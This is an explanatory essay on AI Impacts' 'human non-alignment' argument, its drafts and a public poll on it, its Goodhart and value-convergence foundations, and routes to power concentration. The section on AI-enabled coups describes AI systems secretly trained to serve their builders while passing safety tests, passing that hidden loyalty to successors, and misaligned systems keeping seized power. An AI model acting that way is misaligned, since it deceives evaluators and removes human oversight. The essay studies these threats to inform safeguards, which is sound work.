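# The AI Impacts argument that AI is an existential risk because humans disagree about what is good

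## What the AI Impacts page argues

Human non-alignment is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk to humanity even if it does what people want. Its premise is that people who get along well today have very different ideas of a perfect world. Nobody has the power to build one now, but AI may give some people that power, and almost everyone else may see the result as a catastrophe.

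The argument comes from AI Impacts, a nonprofit that researches questions about the future of AI that matter for decisions today. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded it in 2014, according to *AI Impacts*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grace is still its lead researcher, and AI Impacts says it is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The group keeps a public wiki for researchers, philanthropists and policy-makers. It intends to revise the wiki's pages continuously as disagreements come up, and the wording of this argument changed several times over the summer of 2024.

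*What are existential risks (x-risks)?* gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The second half matters most here, because the futures at issue need not involve extinction. In this report, the term means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its long-run future or of the value in that future.

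Here, "aligned AI" means AI that tries to do what its controllers want, whether or not what they want is good. Christiano calls this "intent alignment". A more familiar argument for existential risk, given in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, supposes that alignment fails. The danger is that AI systems will pursue goals that any human would consider devastating if achieved, and will be competent enough to achieve them. The argument from human non-alignment doesn't depend on such a failure. AI systems may faithfully serve their controllers, and the result may still be terrible for everybody whose goals differ from theirs.

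### Two premises and a conclusion

Grace wrote the argument up with two co-authors, Nathan Young and Josh Hart. In AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, they set it out in three steps, which come to this:

1. People who broadly agree about what is good in the world as it is might, if they had much more power, pick outcomes that others would find catastrophic.
2. AI may enable some people, or some groups, to move the future closer to what they would pick.
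3. Given the first step, the result may be catastrophic by the values of most other people.

In the page's example, a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian might support the same policies today. The utilitarian judges outcomes by the total well-being in them, and the deep ecologist holds that nature has value apart from its use to humans. With unlimited power, the utilitarian might replace the world with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, the deep ecologist might return it to nature, and the Christian might invest in magnificent churches. Each may regard the other two futures as a radical loss.

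The utilitarian, the deep ecologist and the Christian each hold a recognisable moral outlook and now act on it in ways the other two can welcome. AI Impacts has nonetheless grouped the idea with worries about bad people. Its overview *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, last edited on 15 July 2024, lists two considerations under the heading "AI empowers bad human actors". The first is that terrorist groups can at present draw only on the tiny fraction of talented people who share their ideology and favour terrorism, a handicap they would lose if money could buy cognitive labour for any purpose. The second is that perhaps "virtually all people at present" would bring about regrettable outcomes if they suddenly gained unprecedented power. Human non-alignment develops this second idea. Keeping terrorists and would-be tyrants away from powerful AI would not solve the problem it describes,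 because people like these three would still have access.

### The versions of the text

A draft of the list last edited on 18 June 2024 already separated bad actors from ordinary ones. AI Impacts headed the entry on ordinary people "Normal people's utopias are catastrophic to one another", which is blunter than anything in the later versions and probably clearer, and gave no counterargument under it. A different entry covered lone actors with destructive projects. According to that entry, large projects have always needed many workers, which hampers any project that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop. AI could do the work instead, making it easier for a very few people to end the world. Another entry covered technologies that might give small groups extreme destructive power without giving anyone else a defence.

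By 9 August the argument had its own wiki page, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, marked as incomplete and under active work. The three steps are word for word those of the June draft. The example still has only two characters, a utilitarian and a Christian, who both work to reduce poverty now. Later the utilitarian might replace humans with pleasure-producing systems that know nothing of the real world, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. The page adds one counterargument, three quotations and an opening definition. According to the definition, AI would empower specific humans, "many of whom would bring about catastrophe" by most people's standards. This is a stronger claim than the one in the steps, which is only that some people may do so.

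Grace and Young call the argument "human non-alignment" in the finished list. They published a snapshot of the list on the AI Impacts blog on 13 August, and Young last edited the wiki version two days later. Human non-alignment is the fifth of the ten arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024). The list no longer includes the June entries on lone actors and on small groups with destructive technology. Their nearest successor is "catastrophic tools", an argument that AI will speed up the development of dangerous technologies and widen access to them. Grace and Young also add the deep ecologist to the example and remark that the problem is not specific to AI, but that AI may make people face it much sooner, before they have the tools to deal with it.

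In the June version of the first premise, people given much more power might "want" outcomes that "one another" would consider catastrophic. The August version replaces "want" with "choose" and "one another" with "others". Choosing is closer to acting than wanting is, so the later premise makes a stronger claim about what people would do. It also no longer requires that each side consider the other's outcomes catastrophic.

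The August list has two counterarguments, and Grace and Young do not reply to either. The first is that human values might be reasonably similar, possibly after extensive reflection. A version of this is the only counterargument on the wiki page of 9 August. The second is that the argument applies to anything that empowers humans, so it does not show that AI is unusually dangerous among desirable technologies and efforts.

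Both August versions also name three people in support: the blogger Scott Alexander (2018), Grace herself (2022) and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024). Alexander and Carlsmith had each written about moral views that agree in familiar cases and diverge in extreme ones, and Grace had written about goals that compete for the same resources. The wiki describes the three as people who "probably endorse" the argument, and the blog post describes them as people who have "favorably discussed" it. Neither phrase means that they were asked. Young estimated an 80% chance that each person would have endorsed the argument at the time of the quotation, and Grace and Young add that such a person might think another argument stronger or more complete. Since Grace is the primary author of the page, the only real doubt is about Alexander and Carlsmith.

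### What the three steps leave out

Even if both premises are true, an existential catastrophe follows only if at least three further assumptions also hold. None of them is explicit in the list.

The first is that power becomes very unequal. The second premise mentions "some humans or human groups", which suggests this, but it doesn't specify how far ahead of everyone else they would get. Suppose AI made the utilitarian, the deep ecologist and the Christian each a thousand times more powerful. None of them could rebuild the world without the consent of the other two, so they would have to bargain, divide things up or fight. The catastrophe in the example happens when one of them can ignore the others.

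The argument also assumes that the people who hold this power will use it to impose the future they prefer. But someone may think a world of pleasure machines is the best possible world and still refuse to force it on people who loathe it, because they respect those people, doubt the theory, or have made a promise that rules it out. Changing "want" to "choose" partly avoids this problem by assuming that people would choose to impose such a future, but gives no reason to expect that they would. The second premise is also weak here, because a future "closer to" what somebody would choose could be the present world with somewhat more churches.

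Finally, for the argument to work, the winners' arrangements must become practically irreversible, because permanence is part of what makes a risk existential. None of the three steps addresses how long the arrangements would last. A regime that most people found unbearable, but that fell after thirty years, would be a disaster of a kind that has happened before.

The argument also changes whose judgement counts. The first premise is about outcomes that "others" would consider catastrophic, while the conclusion is about the values of "most other humans". The example supports this change only if most people would react to a world of churches, wilderness or pleasure machines as the two losing characters do. That may well be true of the pleasure machines, but it is less obvious for a future that follows the ideals of a religion with a very large following.

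Even if all of this is granted, the conclusion is modest. Each of the three steps contains the word "may", and the last gives no probability that the outcome would be catastrophic. AI Impacts came closest to an estimate in the July overview, where it judged that the considerations about bad actors and about suddenly empowered people raise the chance of such a scenario, "but not massively".

The group's surveys of AI researchers, four of which Grace has led, do not estimate this risk separately. In 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. As AI Impacts explained in October 2025, one version asked about human inability to control advanced AI, which is a different danger. The other two asked about AI advances in general, without separating the causes.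 It is also unclear whether respondents would count control of the world by a few humans as disempowerment of the human species.

### A survey of the American public

While writing the list, Grace and Young tested how people outside the field respond to the argument by polling about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Grace reported the results in September 2024 in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. She called it a "small and scrappy poll", without careful analysis or error checking. AI Impacts recruited the participants through Positly, an online service, and as far as Grace could recall, selected them only for being in America.

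Each participant first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven arguments, answered questions about it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the arguments were those on the list. The eleventh was a control. It had the same introduction, which presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument itself was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

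In the main round, 65% of people gave the same probability before and after, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise, excluding the control, was about 1.3 percentage points. Initial estimates were already high, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. The three arguments that raised estimates most were human non-alignment, catastrophic tools, and the argument that AI will make events move too fast for human control. Grace described these as arguments about normal human processes getting out of hand. The arguments about dangerous new agents, which dominate much of the writing on AI risk, ranked lower, and the argument from expert opinion ranked last.

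The ranking deserves limited weight because a few people answering differently could reorder it. If the 500 participants were divided evenly among the eleven arguments, about 45 people read each one, and at the overall rates about nine of them would have raised their estimates and seven would have lowered them. The answer format also affected the results. Participants changed their estimates more often with a slider than with buttons or a text box, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, and they gave much lower initial estimates with buttons.

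The control argument ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates of the probability of doom, which is some evidence that the changes in probability depended on what the arguments said. However, it ranked third from the top for being "compelling", perhaps because people were judging whether AI will in fact make a lot of music, which they could reasonably find compelling. Either way, the ratings are weak evidence of whether people saw a threat. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of doom from 26% to zero. All eleven arguments averaged between 2 and 3 on that scale.

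The main round also showed the arguments without counterarguments. In the much smaller first round, participants saw counterarguments beneath each argument, as readers of the wiki do. Of those 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Grace and Young came to think that the counterarguments had led people to lower their estimates, because estimates rose overall in the second and fourth rounds, which left the counterarguments out.

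## Why people who agree today might want incompatible futures

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. AI Impacts supports it only with the example of the utilitarian and the Christian and the passages from Alexander, Carlsmith and Grace. Those passages give two different reasons why people's goals might come to conflict.

### Moral systems that fit the same everyday cases

Nearly everyone agrees that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, and Alexander argues that people judge a moral system largely by whether it fits cases like these. Plausible systems therefore agree about these cases, though for different reasons. Utilitarians recommend charity because it increases well-being, religious believers because God wants it, and deontologists, who judge acts by rules, because the rules require it. In everyday life, people rarely have to find out which reason matters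 most to them.

The answers differ in situations far from everyday life. In Alexander's deliberately absurd examples, the utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, the believer sings praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and the deontologist has to become a libertarian. Alexander compares this to the trains around San Francisco, in a passage Carlsmith also quotes. A passenger can take any line between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but further on the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

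The following numbers are invented to illustrate the point.

| Option | Value to the utilitarian | Value to the believer |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty relief | 10 | 9 |
| Hospitals | 8 | 8 |
| Pleasure machines | 1,000 | 0 |
| Churches | 0 | 1,000 |

While only the first two options exist, both people choose poverty relief, and an observer could reasonably conclude that they share the same values. Once the other two become possible, each person's best option is worthless to the other. If the utilitarian decides, the value of the outcome to the believer drops from 9 to 0. Neither person has changed their mind, but across all four options their values are negatively correlated, at about −0.35.

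The example shows only that the premise is coherent, because the zeros are assumed. If the believer valued the pleasure machines at 700, they would be far better off under the utilitarian than they are now. So the premise depends on whether what one person values most, out of a much larger set of options, tends to be worthless to others or merely second best.

### When a correlation breaks down

Carlsmith approaches this question through extremal Goodhart, an idea from the literature on AI risk. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. In the extremal version, two measures that agree over ordinary options diverge when someone maximizes one of them over a much larger set. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that value is fragile, so that a future shaped by slightly wrong goals could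 be worth almost nothing. Carlsmith regards extremal Goodhart as the closest thing to a formal argument for this claim, and asks why it would apply to AI systems but not to other people.

Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures include one perfect experience repeated forever, and people living in machines that give them wonderful experiences without any contact with reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends hold views that imply such futures are fine. If they would still hold those views after reflection, then to Yudkowsky they are like a paperclip maximiser, the standard hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians with negative utilitarians, who care about reducing suffering. The two groups think alike and belong to the same blogging communities, but at the extreme one wants a universe full of bliss and the other wants nothing to exist.

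In the passage AI Impacts quotes, the comparison of utilitarians follows Carlsmith's summary of what Alexander "suggests", so Carlsmith and Alexander are less independent as sources than they look.

Imperfect agreement isn't enough for a catastrophe. Suppose the values that the utilitarian and the believer assign to outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions, with a correlation of 0.8. The utilitarian picks an outcome 5 standard deviations above average on their own scale. On the believer's scale, that outcome is expected to be 0.8 × 5 = 4 standard deviations above average, and in about 95% of cases it lies between 2.8 and 5.2. The believer might have preferred something else, but has still done extremely well. Even with a correlation of 0.2, the expected result would be 1 standard deviation above the believer's average.

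Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a general result of this kind about optimising an imperfect measure of a goal. For the argument here, the measure would be the values of the person in charge and the goal would be somebody else's values. If the goal and its discrepancy from the measure are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy does, the goal keeps rising in proportion to the measure. The correlation between the two still falls towards zero among the highest-scoring options, because those options barely differ on the measure, so most of the difference between them comes from the discrepancy. But all of them are excellent by both standards, which is why Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". A correlation that fades among the top options is therefore not enough for a catastrophe either.

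The outcome can be much worse if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous discrepancies are far more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that pushing the measure can then be useless or even harmful for the goal. In the harmful example that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, a very high score almost always comes from a huge discrepancy, and huge discrepancies go with low values of the goal, so the goal falls to its minimum. Pleasure machines would fit this pattern if producing pleasure and nothing else makes them both so efficient for the utilitarian and worthless to the believer.

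The relationship between two measures may also change in unfamiliar conditions. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, count this as one form of extremal Goodhart and give the example of wind speed, which relates to height differently above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Someone who had measured that relationship perfectly near the ground would still be wrong about wind speeds higher up. Alexander's train lines are another example.

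The premise depends on something like this being true of human values, which Carlsmith doesn't claim to have shown. He writes that one would "need to say a lot more" about when and why the correlation breaks down. As he states the argument, when it does break down, the best outcome for one person is no better for another than a random outcome. How bad that is depends on the range of possible outcomes. A random choice among the policies that governments now consider might be tolerable, but a random arrangement of all the matter within reach would contain no people. The same ambiguity arises in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, where "catastrophic" means only that the result is as bad as if nobody had optimised. A commenter objected that this need not be very bad.

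Carlsmith supports the premise less fully than the quotation suggests. He thinks that a great many humans would do "way better-than-paperclips" if they had total power, both in not killing everyone and in making the future a nice place to live. He is partly trying to challenge the argument about AI. If differences between humans turn out not to be disastrous under extreme optimisation, then people may have overestimated how fragile value is in the case of AI too.

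### Goals that compete for the same resources

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. These goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are rivals for it. Their goals are resource-sensitive, meaning that each is better achieved with more resources.

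This helps explain why people who get along today might not later. A believer who wants churches and a utilitarian who wants pleasure machines could build them side by side, and if the believer wanted only one magnificent cathedral, almost everything else would be left for the utilitarian. The conflict becomes severe if both always want more.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, analyses a formal model of the mechanism, due to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the world has several valuable features, and increasing any of them uses more of a limited pool of resources. If someone maximises a measure that leaves out some of the features, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources that supported it could go to a feature that the measure includes. Neth has in mind measures such as publication counts, which leave out the quality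 of research, but the same reasoning applies if the person in charge gives no weight to something that others care about.

People may still gain when the future is controlled by someone who ignores part of what they value. In one of Neth's examples, a world's full value is the sum of its happiness and beauty. The best achievable world has about 3.3 of each, while someone who maximises happiness alone produces about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world starts with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, and a person who cares about both is worse off. If it starts with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, and that person is better off.

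According to Neth, a loss is certain in the long run if some omitted feature is present now and every possible world with the minimum amount of it is worse than the present one. A believer who thinks a world without worship is worthless, however happy its inhabitants, meets this condition, but someone who would accept much less beauty in exchange for an end to disease may not.

The passage that AI Impacts quotes from Grace is also heavily qualified. It is about utility maximisers, agents that always do whatever scores highest on a single consistent scale, and she discusses them to argue that advanced AI systems may not be like this. No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are intractable, and humans are "pseudo-agents, at best", although she finds them close enough to maximisers "to be alarming". Most people who like churches do not see every mountain as wasted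 building stone. The premise holds only if some people would come to think that way if they had the power, or would give instructions to an AI that thought that way.

Later in the same post, Grace argues that small differences in values may be harmless. Yudkowsky's examples show that value doesn't survive the complete loss of one component, such as the dislike of boredom. She compares calling value fragile because of these examples to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Image generators trained on many faces make small errors, but they almost never leave out the nose.

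Her distinction also applies to differences between people. Suppose two people value both pleasure and worship, one in the ratio 10 to 9 and the other in the ratio 9 to 10. If the first devotes all resources to pleasure, the second still gets 90% of the value of their own ideal world. If the second had cared only about worship, they would have got nothing. The premise is most convincing for people who differ by omission, as the utilitarian and the Christian do, and much less convincing for people who care about the same things in slightly different proportions.

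### Convergence on reflection

The first counterargument Grace and Young list is that people's values might be similar, at least after reflection. If long, well-informed thought led the utilitarian and the believer to largely the same values before they remade the world, their present ideals would matter little.

Carlsmith calls robust convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, but nobody has shown that they are similar enough to produce convergence. He adds that many human values are partial. Bob wants good things for Bob and his family, and Sally wants them for Sally and hers. They could agree about every question of fact and still want different people to have the resources.

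In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse grant that much moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and very capable AI advisers could settle many such disputes. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, for several reasons.

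Goods like health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ultimate goals can want them. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of satisfied preferences both want good health. With much more power, the first might design a life of undifferentiated bliss in which hardly any preferences remain. People also agree because they have strong incentives to conform. In 1890, under pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

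Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close today could end up far apart after much more of it. In a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse model reflection as random drift from a common starting point. In this model, the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so four times as much reflection doubles it. The model illustrates how views could diverge, but it isn't evidence that they would, because it includes nothing that pulls views together, and whether good arguments do so is the point in dispute.

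The AI Impacts argument makes a similar point about moral progress, such as the spread of democracy and the decline of slavery, which some people find reassuring. The trend may be an accident of which countries industrialised first or won wars, or it may reflect what suits an industrial economy. Either way, it might not continue in a world where human labour has no economic value.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is that widespread convergence is unlikely whether or not there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If there are, people may well come to believe the same things, but the truth could be so alien to them that they would not act on it. If there are no such facts, people would have to reach the same views despite starting with different ones and having different ideas about how to reflect. Even two committed classical utilitarians would need to agree about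 what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that humans would converge with each other but not with AI systems and aliens, because the preferences humans share are too weak to bring this about. They think it more likely that almost nobody would converge, or that beings of very different kinds would.

This conclusion concerns a demanding kind of convergence. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and they ask whether people would agree closely enough to reach one of them. The objection on the list requires only that values become similar enough that one person's ideal would not be a catastrophe for another. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best kind of pleasure might each think that the other's ideal future would waste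 most of the universe, but still not find it terrible to live in.

Some readers also told MacAskill and Moorhouse that they expected to end up, after reflection, wanting other people to get what those people want. That would make one person's rule less frightening to others, even if they disagreed about what is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse are doubtful, because people may change enormously as they reflect. They compare this hope to a six-year-old's certainty of staying best friends with a classmate forever.

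In practice, reflection helps only if powerful people do it and act on the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would reject the idea, expect their views to survive it unchanged, or regard their more reflective selves as undesirably alien. Politicians already tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and a ruler with a superintelligent adviser could do the same.

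### Trends in what people say they value

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) provides some evidence on whether values are converging now. It uses the World Values Survey, which has interviewed nationally representative samples since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries to the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured how widely the averages spread in each round.

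The spread grew for 27 of the 40 values. It grew most for questions about tolerance and personal freedom. The increase was 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution and 61% for euthanasia. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who thought obedience was an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

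The overall trend is weaker than these examples suggest. On average, countries moved only slightly further from the global midpoint over time (a standardised coefficient of 0.05), and they diverged more slowly in later rounds. Neighbouring countries became more alike. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which increased in some and decreased in others. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the study as a reason to doubt that values are converging overall, but say they have not vetted it and that the choice and weighting of questions raise serious problems.

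Even a much larger effect would be weak evidence about whether people's views would converge on reflection. The survey records what people think now, however little they have thought about it, and under the same pressures to conform that make present agreement hard to interpret. Some of the divergence arose because opinion changed in rich Western countries but not elsewhere, which could also happen partway through a slow and uneven convergence. The questions are also about familiar matters, namely divorce, child-rearing and cheating on taxes. A trend towards agreement on these would be equally weak evidence for convergence, since people can come to agree about divorce without agreeing about what to do with a galaxy.

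## How AI could give some people power over the rest

People who want to reshape a galaxy in incompatible ways endanger one another only if one of them gains the power to do so. AI Impacts therefore relies on its second premise, that AI may help some people bring about futures closer to what they would choose. Whether that makes those people dangerous depends on how much AI helps everyone else.

### Equal and unequal gains

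Suppose that how much a person can impose on the world depends on their share of the total power. If three people have one unit each, each has a third of the total. If AI multiplies everyone's power by a thousand, each still has a third. If AI multiplies only one person's power by a thousand, that person has 1,000 of the 1,002 units, or 99.8%. The other two still have one unit each, but their shares fall to about 0.1%, so they lose almost all their influence.

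Equal gains from AI can still be dangerous. Destroying things can be easier than protecting them, so a world in which anyone could start a pandemic would be in danger even if everyone had equal power. Competition can also leave everybody worse off when each side takes risks because its rivals do. But Grace and Young cover these dangers under separate arguments, "catastrophic tools" and "multi-agent dynamics", and neither depends on what people would do with total power. If the utilitarian, the deep ecologist and the Christian all became a thousand times richer, each could give two-thirds of their wealth to the others and still have far more than now. The argument from human non-alignment is strongest when AI helps a few people much more than the rest.

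Those few may not need a large lead at first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason why a small one might grow. If two countries are on the same growth curve, one a year ahead of the other, and output doubles every year, the leader always has twice as much output as the follower. But if growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, the ratio between their outputs increases even though the lead is still one year.

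For example, let the follower's output in year *t* be 1/(10 − *t*), and the leader's 1/(9 − *t*). At the start the leader is 11% ahead. After eight years it has twice the follower's output, and about eleven months later it has eleven times as much. No real economy could follow this curve to the end, because the formula makes the leader's output infinite in year nine. But a country that followed it for long enough could make its temporary advantage permanent by using it to claim unexploited resources. In the extreme case that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers, almost all global power ends up with one country, one company or even one person.

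### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the main account of how a few people might take power illegitimately. Davidson also discussed it in August 2025 in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP. A coup needs soldiers and officials, who might refuse to take part. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle.

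One way to gain power is to replace the people who might refuse orders. A head of state or a military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that leader rather than the law. A human officer ordered to fire on a crowd may hesitate, leak the plan or change sides, but an AI system that does whatever its controller wants would not. The replacement might not look sinister as it happens, since each new system may well be cheaper or better than the people it replaces.

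The people who build an AI system could also train it to secretly serve them while it seems to serve its official users. If the system passed its safety tests, other institutions, including the armed forces, might adopt it, and it could later act for its builders. The developers who pose this danger may hold no public office. AI systems that help to build their successors might also pass this hidden loyalty on to them.

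Finally, a small group might keep the strongest capabilities to itself. If only that group could use systems that surpass human experts at strategy, persuasion, cyberattack or weapons development, it could outmatch the institutions that are supposed to restrain it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal use of AI, describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system. Without proper oversight, they begin using it to consolidate power and pursue their own objectives.

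All of this works best with AI that is aligned with its controllers, so progress on that kind of alignment would make such coups easier unless developers also restricted what controllers could ask for. If alignment is poor, the AI systems that the plotters rely on to seize power may keep it for themselves, and the plotters will already have pushed aside the humans who could have helped to keep those systems in check.

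Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers make and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier.

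These measures would probably help, mostly because plotters would have to defeat several at once, but each is weaker alone. A rule against misuse restrains the head of a company only if someone else can stop that person from changing it, and auditors have to find what skilled people have tried to hide. Sharing access narrows any one group's lead but also gives more people dangerous capabilities.

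### Power without a coup

A general who wants only high office and a palace could stage a coup while agreeing with most citizens about nearly every moral question. Human non-alignment, by contrast, requires people's values to diverge once they have enough power, but it doesn't require crime or malice. It would apply to a government that won a fair election and kept to the constitution, a company that became dominant by selling better products, or the leading country in the growth example above, which didn't break any rules.

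A safeguard against coups might do nothing about human non-alignment. An AI system that refused every unlawful order would still help a parliament cover the planet with churches if the law allowed it. If AI-enabled coups are likely, that supports the AI Impacts argument by showing at least one way that power could become as unequal as the argument requires. But it isn't evidence of what most people would do with such power.

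In a different scenario, no human group has to end up in charge. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems can't run without their labour and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

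AI could weaken both. Companies and governments that kept relying on human workers would lose out to competitors that used AI. Workers now receive about 60% of US national output, and that income pays for most of what households buy and provides much of the state's tax revenue. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to spend, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. Businesses and governments would then have less reason to look after people. The state could redistribute the profits, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

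This can happen without anyone intending it, as people and institutions follow their own incentives. In the worst case, humans eventually cannot secure even food and shelter. Owning the machines may not be enough protection. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

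Like human non-alignment, gradual disempowerment can happen when each AI system does what its users ask. But with human non-alignment somebody gets the future they want, even if everyone else hates it, while with gradual disempowerment the utilitarian and the Christian may both fail to get theirs. This makes it harder to choose a remedy, because spreading powerful AI widely would make it more difficult for one group to dominate but wouldn't relieve the competitive pressure to hand decisions over to machines.

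### The objection that everything empowers people

The second counterargument that Grace and Young list is that printing, electricity and economic growth have also helped people get more of what they want. If AI is dangerous for that reason, these seem to be dangerous too. This counterargument could be sound even if AI posed a serious risk, but an argument that would have applied equally to the printing press is a poor reason to worry about AI in particular.

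The best reply is that earlier technologies made rulers stronger but left them dependent on other people. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who attributed the growth of responsive government partly to this dependence. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

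Rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar revenue, offer some evidence that this dependence matters. Their governments can become more independent of citizens because they need less tax from them, and can use the revenue to keep elites and the army loyal. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI could similarly make states less dependent on citizens for tax revenue, policing, the military and the courts, while also making states more capable. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes such a change in surveillance, which AI makes far cheaper and less labour-intensive. But according to the same paper, AI systems "do not originate authoritarian practices", and governments spied on their citizens long before they had AI.

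This reply gives a real difference between AI and the printing press, but it covers less than the AI Impacts argument does because it applies only to AI that replaces people. AI that only made everybody more productive would be much like electricity, and the objection would still stand. AI would also have to replace people in many kinds of work. A ruler with automated soldiers still needs people to make the chips, maintain the power stations and repair the soldiers, until machines can do that as well.

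Dependence on people has often been a weak restraint, though the reply also assumes it has been an effective one. As Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, states have taken away rights and committed genocide while relying on human labour. In their view, this dependence still left people with some influence and caused systems that failed to meet basic needs to collapse eventually. On this account, AI would mainly remove a limit on how long a terrible regime can last and how far it can go.

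The reply also does not show that rulers would gain more than their opponents. A resistance movement is short of workers too, and AI could organise its supplies, write its software and expose official lies. Which side benefits more depends on who has the better systems and the computers to run them.

### Who controls the most capable systems in 2026

Nobody today has the kind of power these scenarios involve, but recent events give some indication of how few people control leading AI systems and who can say no to them.

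Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Public shareholders will divide the remaining 49.9%. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing this control.

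The founders' power has limits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees, elects a majority of the board. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. But the Trust has not always had a majority in practice. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports that in early October, before the share sale, the Trust had four of the seven board seats, but one was vacant. That left it with three of six sitting directors, and the chief executive, who is one of the founders, had the deciding vote in a tie.

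This is evidence that a handful of people can control a leading AI developer, and so perhaps decide who gets its best systems first. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, which usually keeps founders in control, so this kind of control isn't evidence of anything sinister. Controlling a company also gives people much less power than controlling a country, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

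Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, sought assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the Pentagon had never before given an American company this designation.

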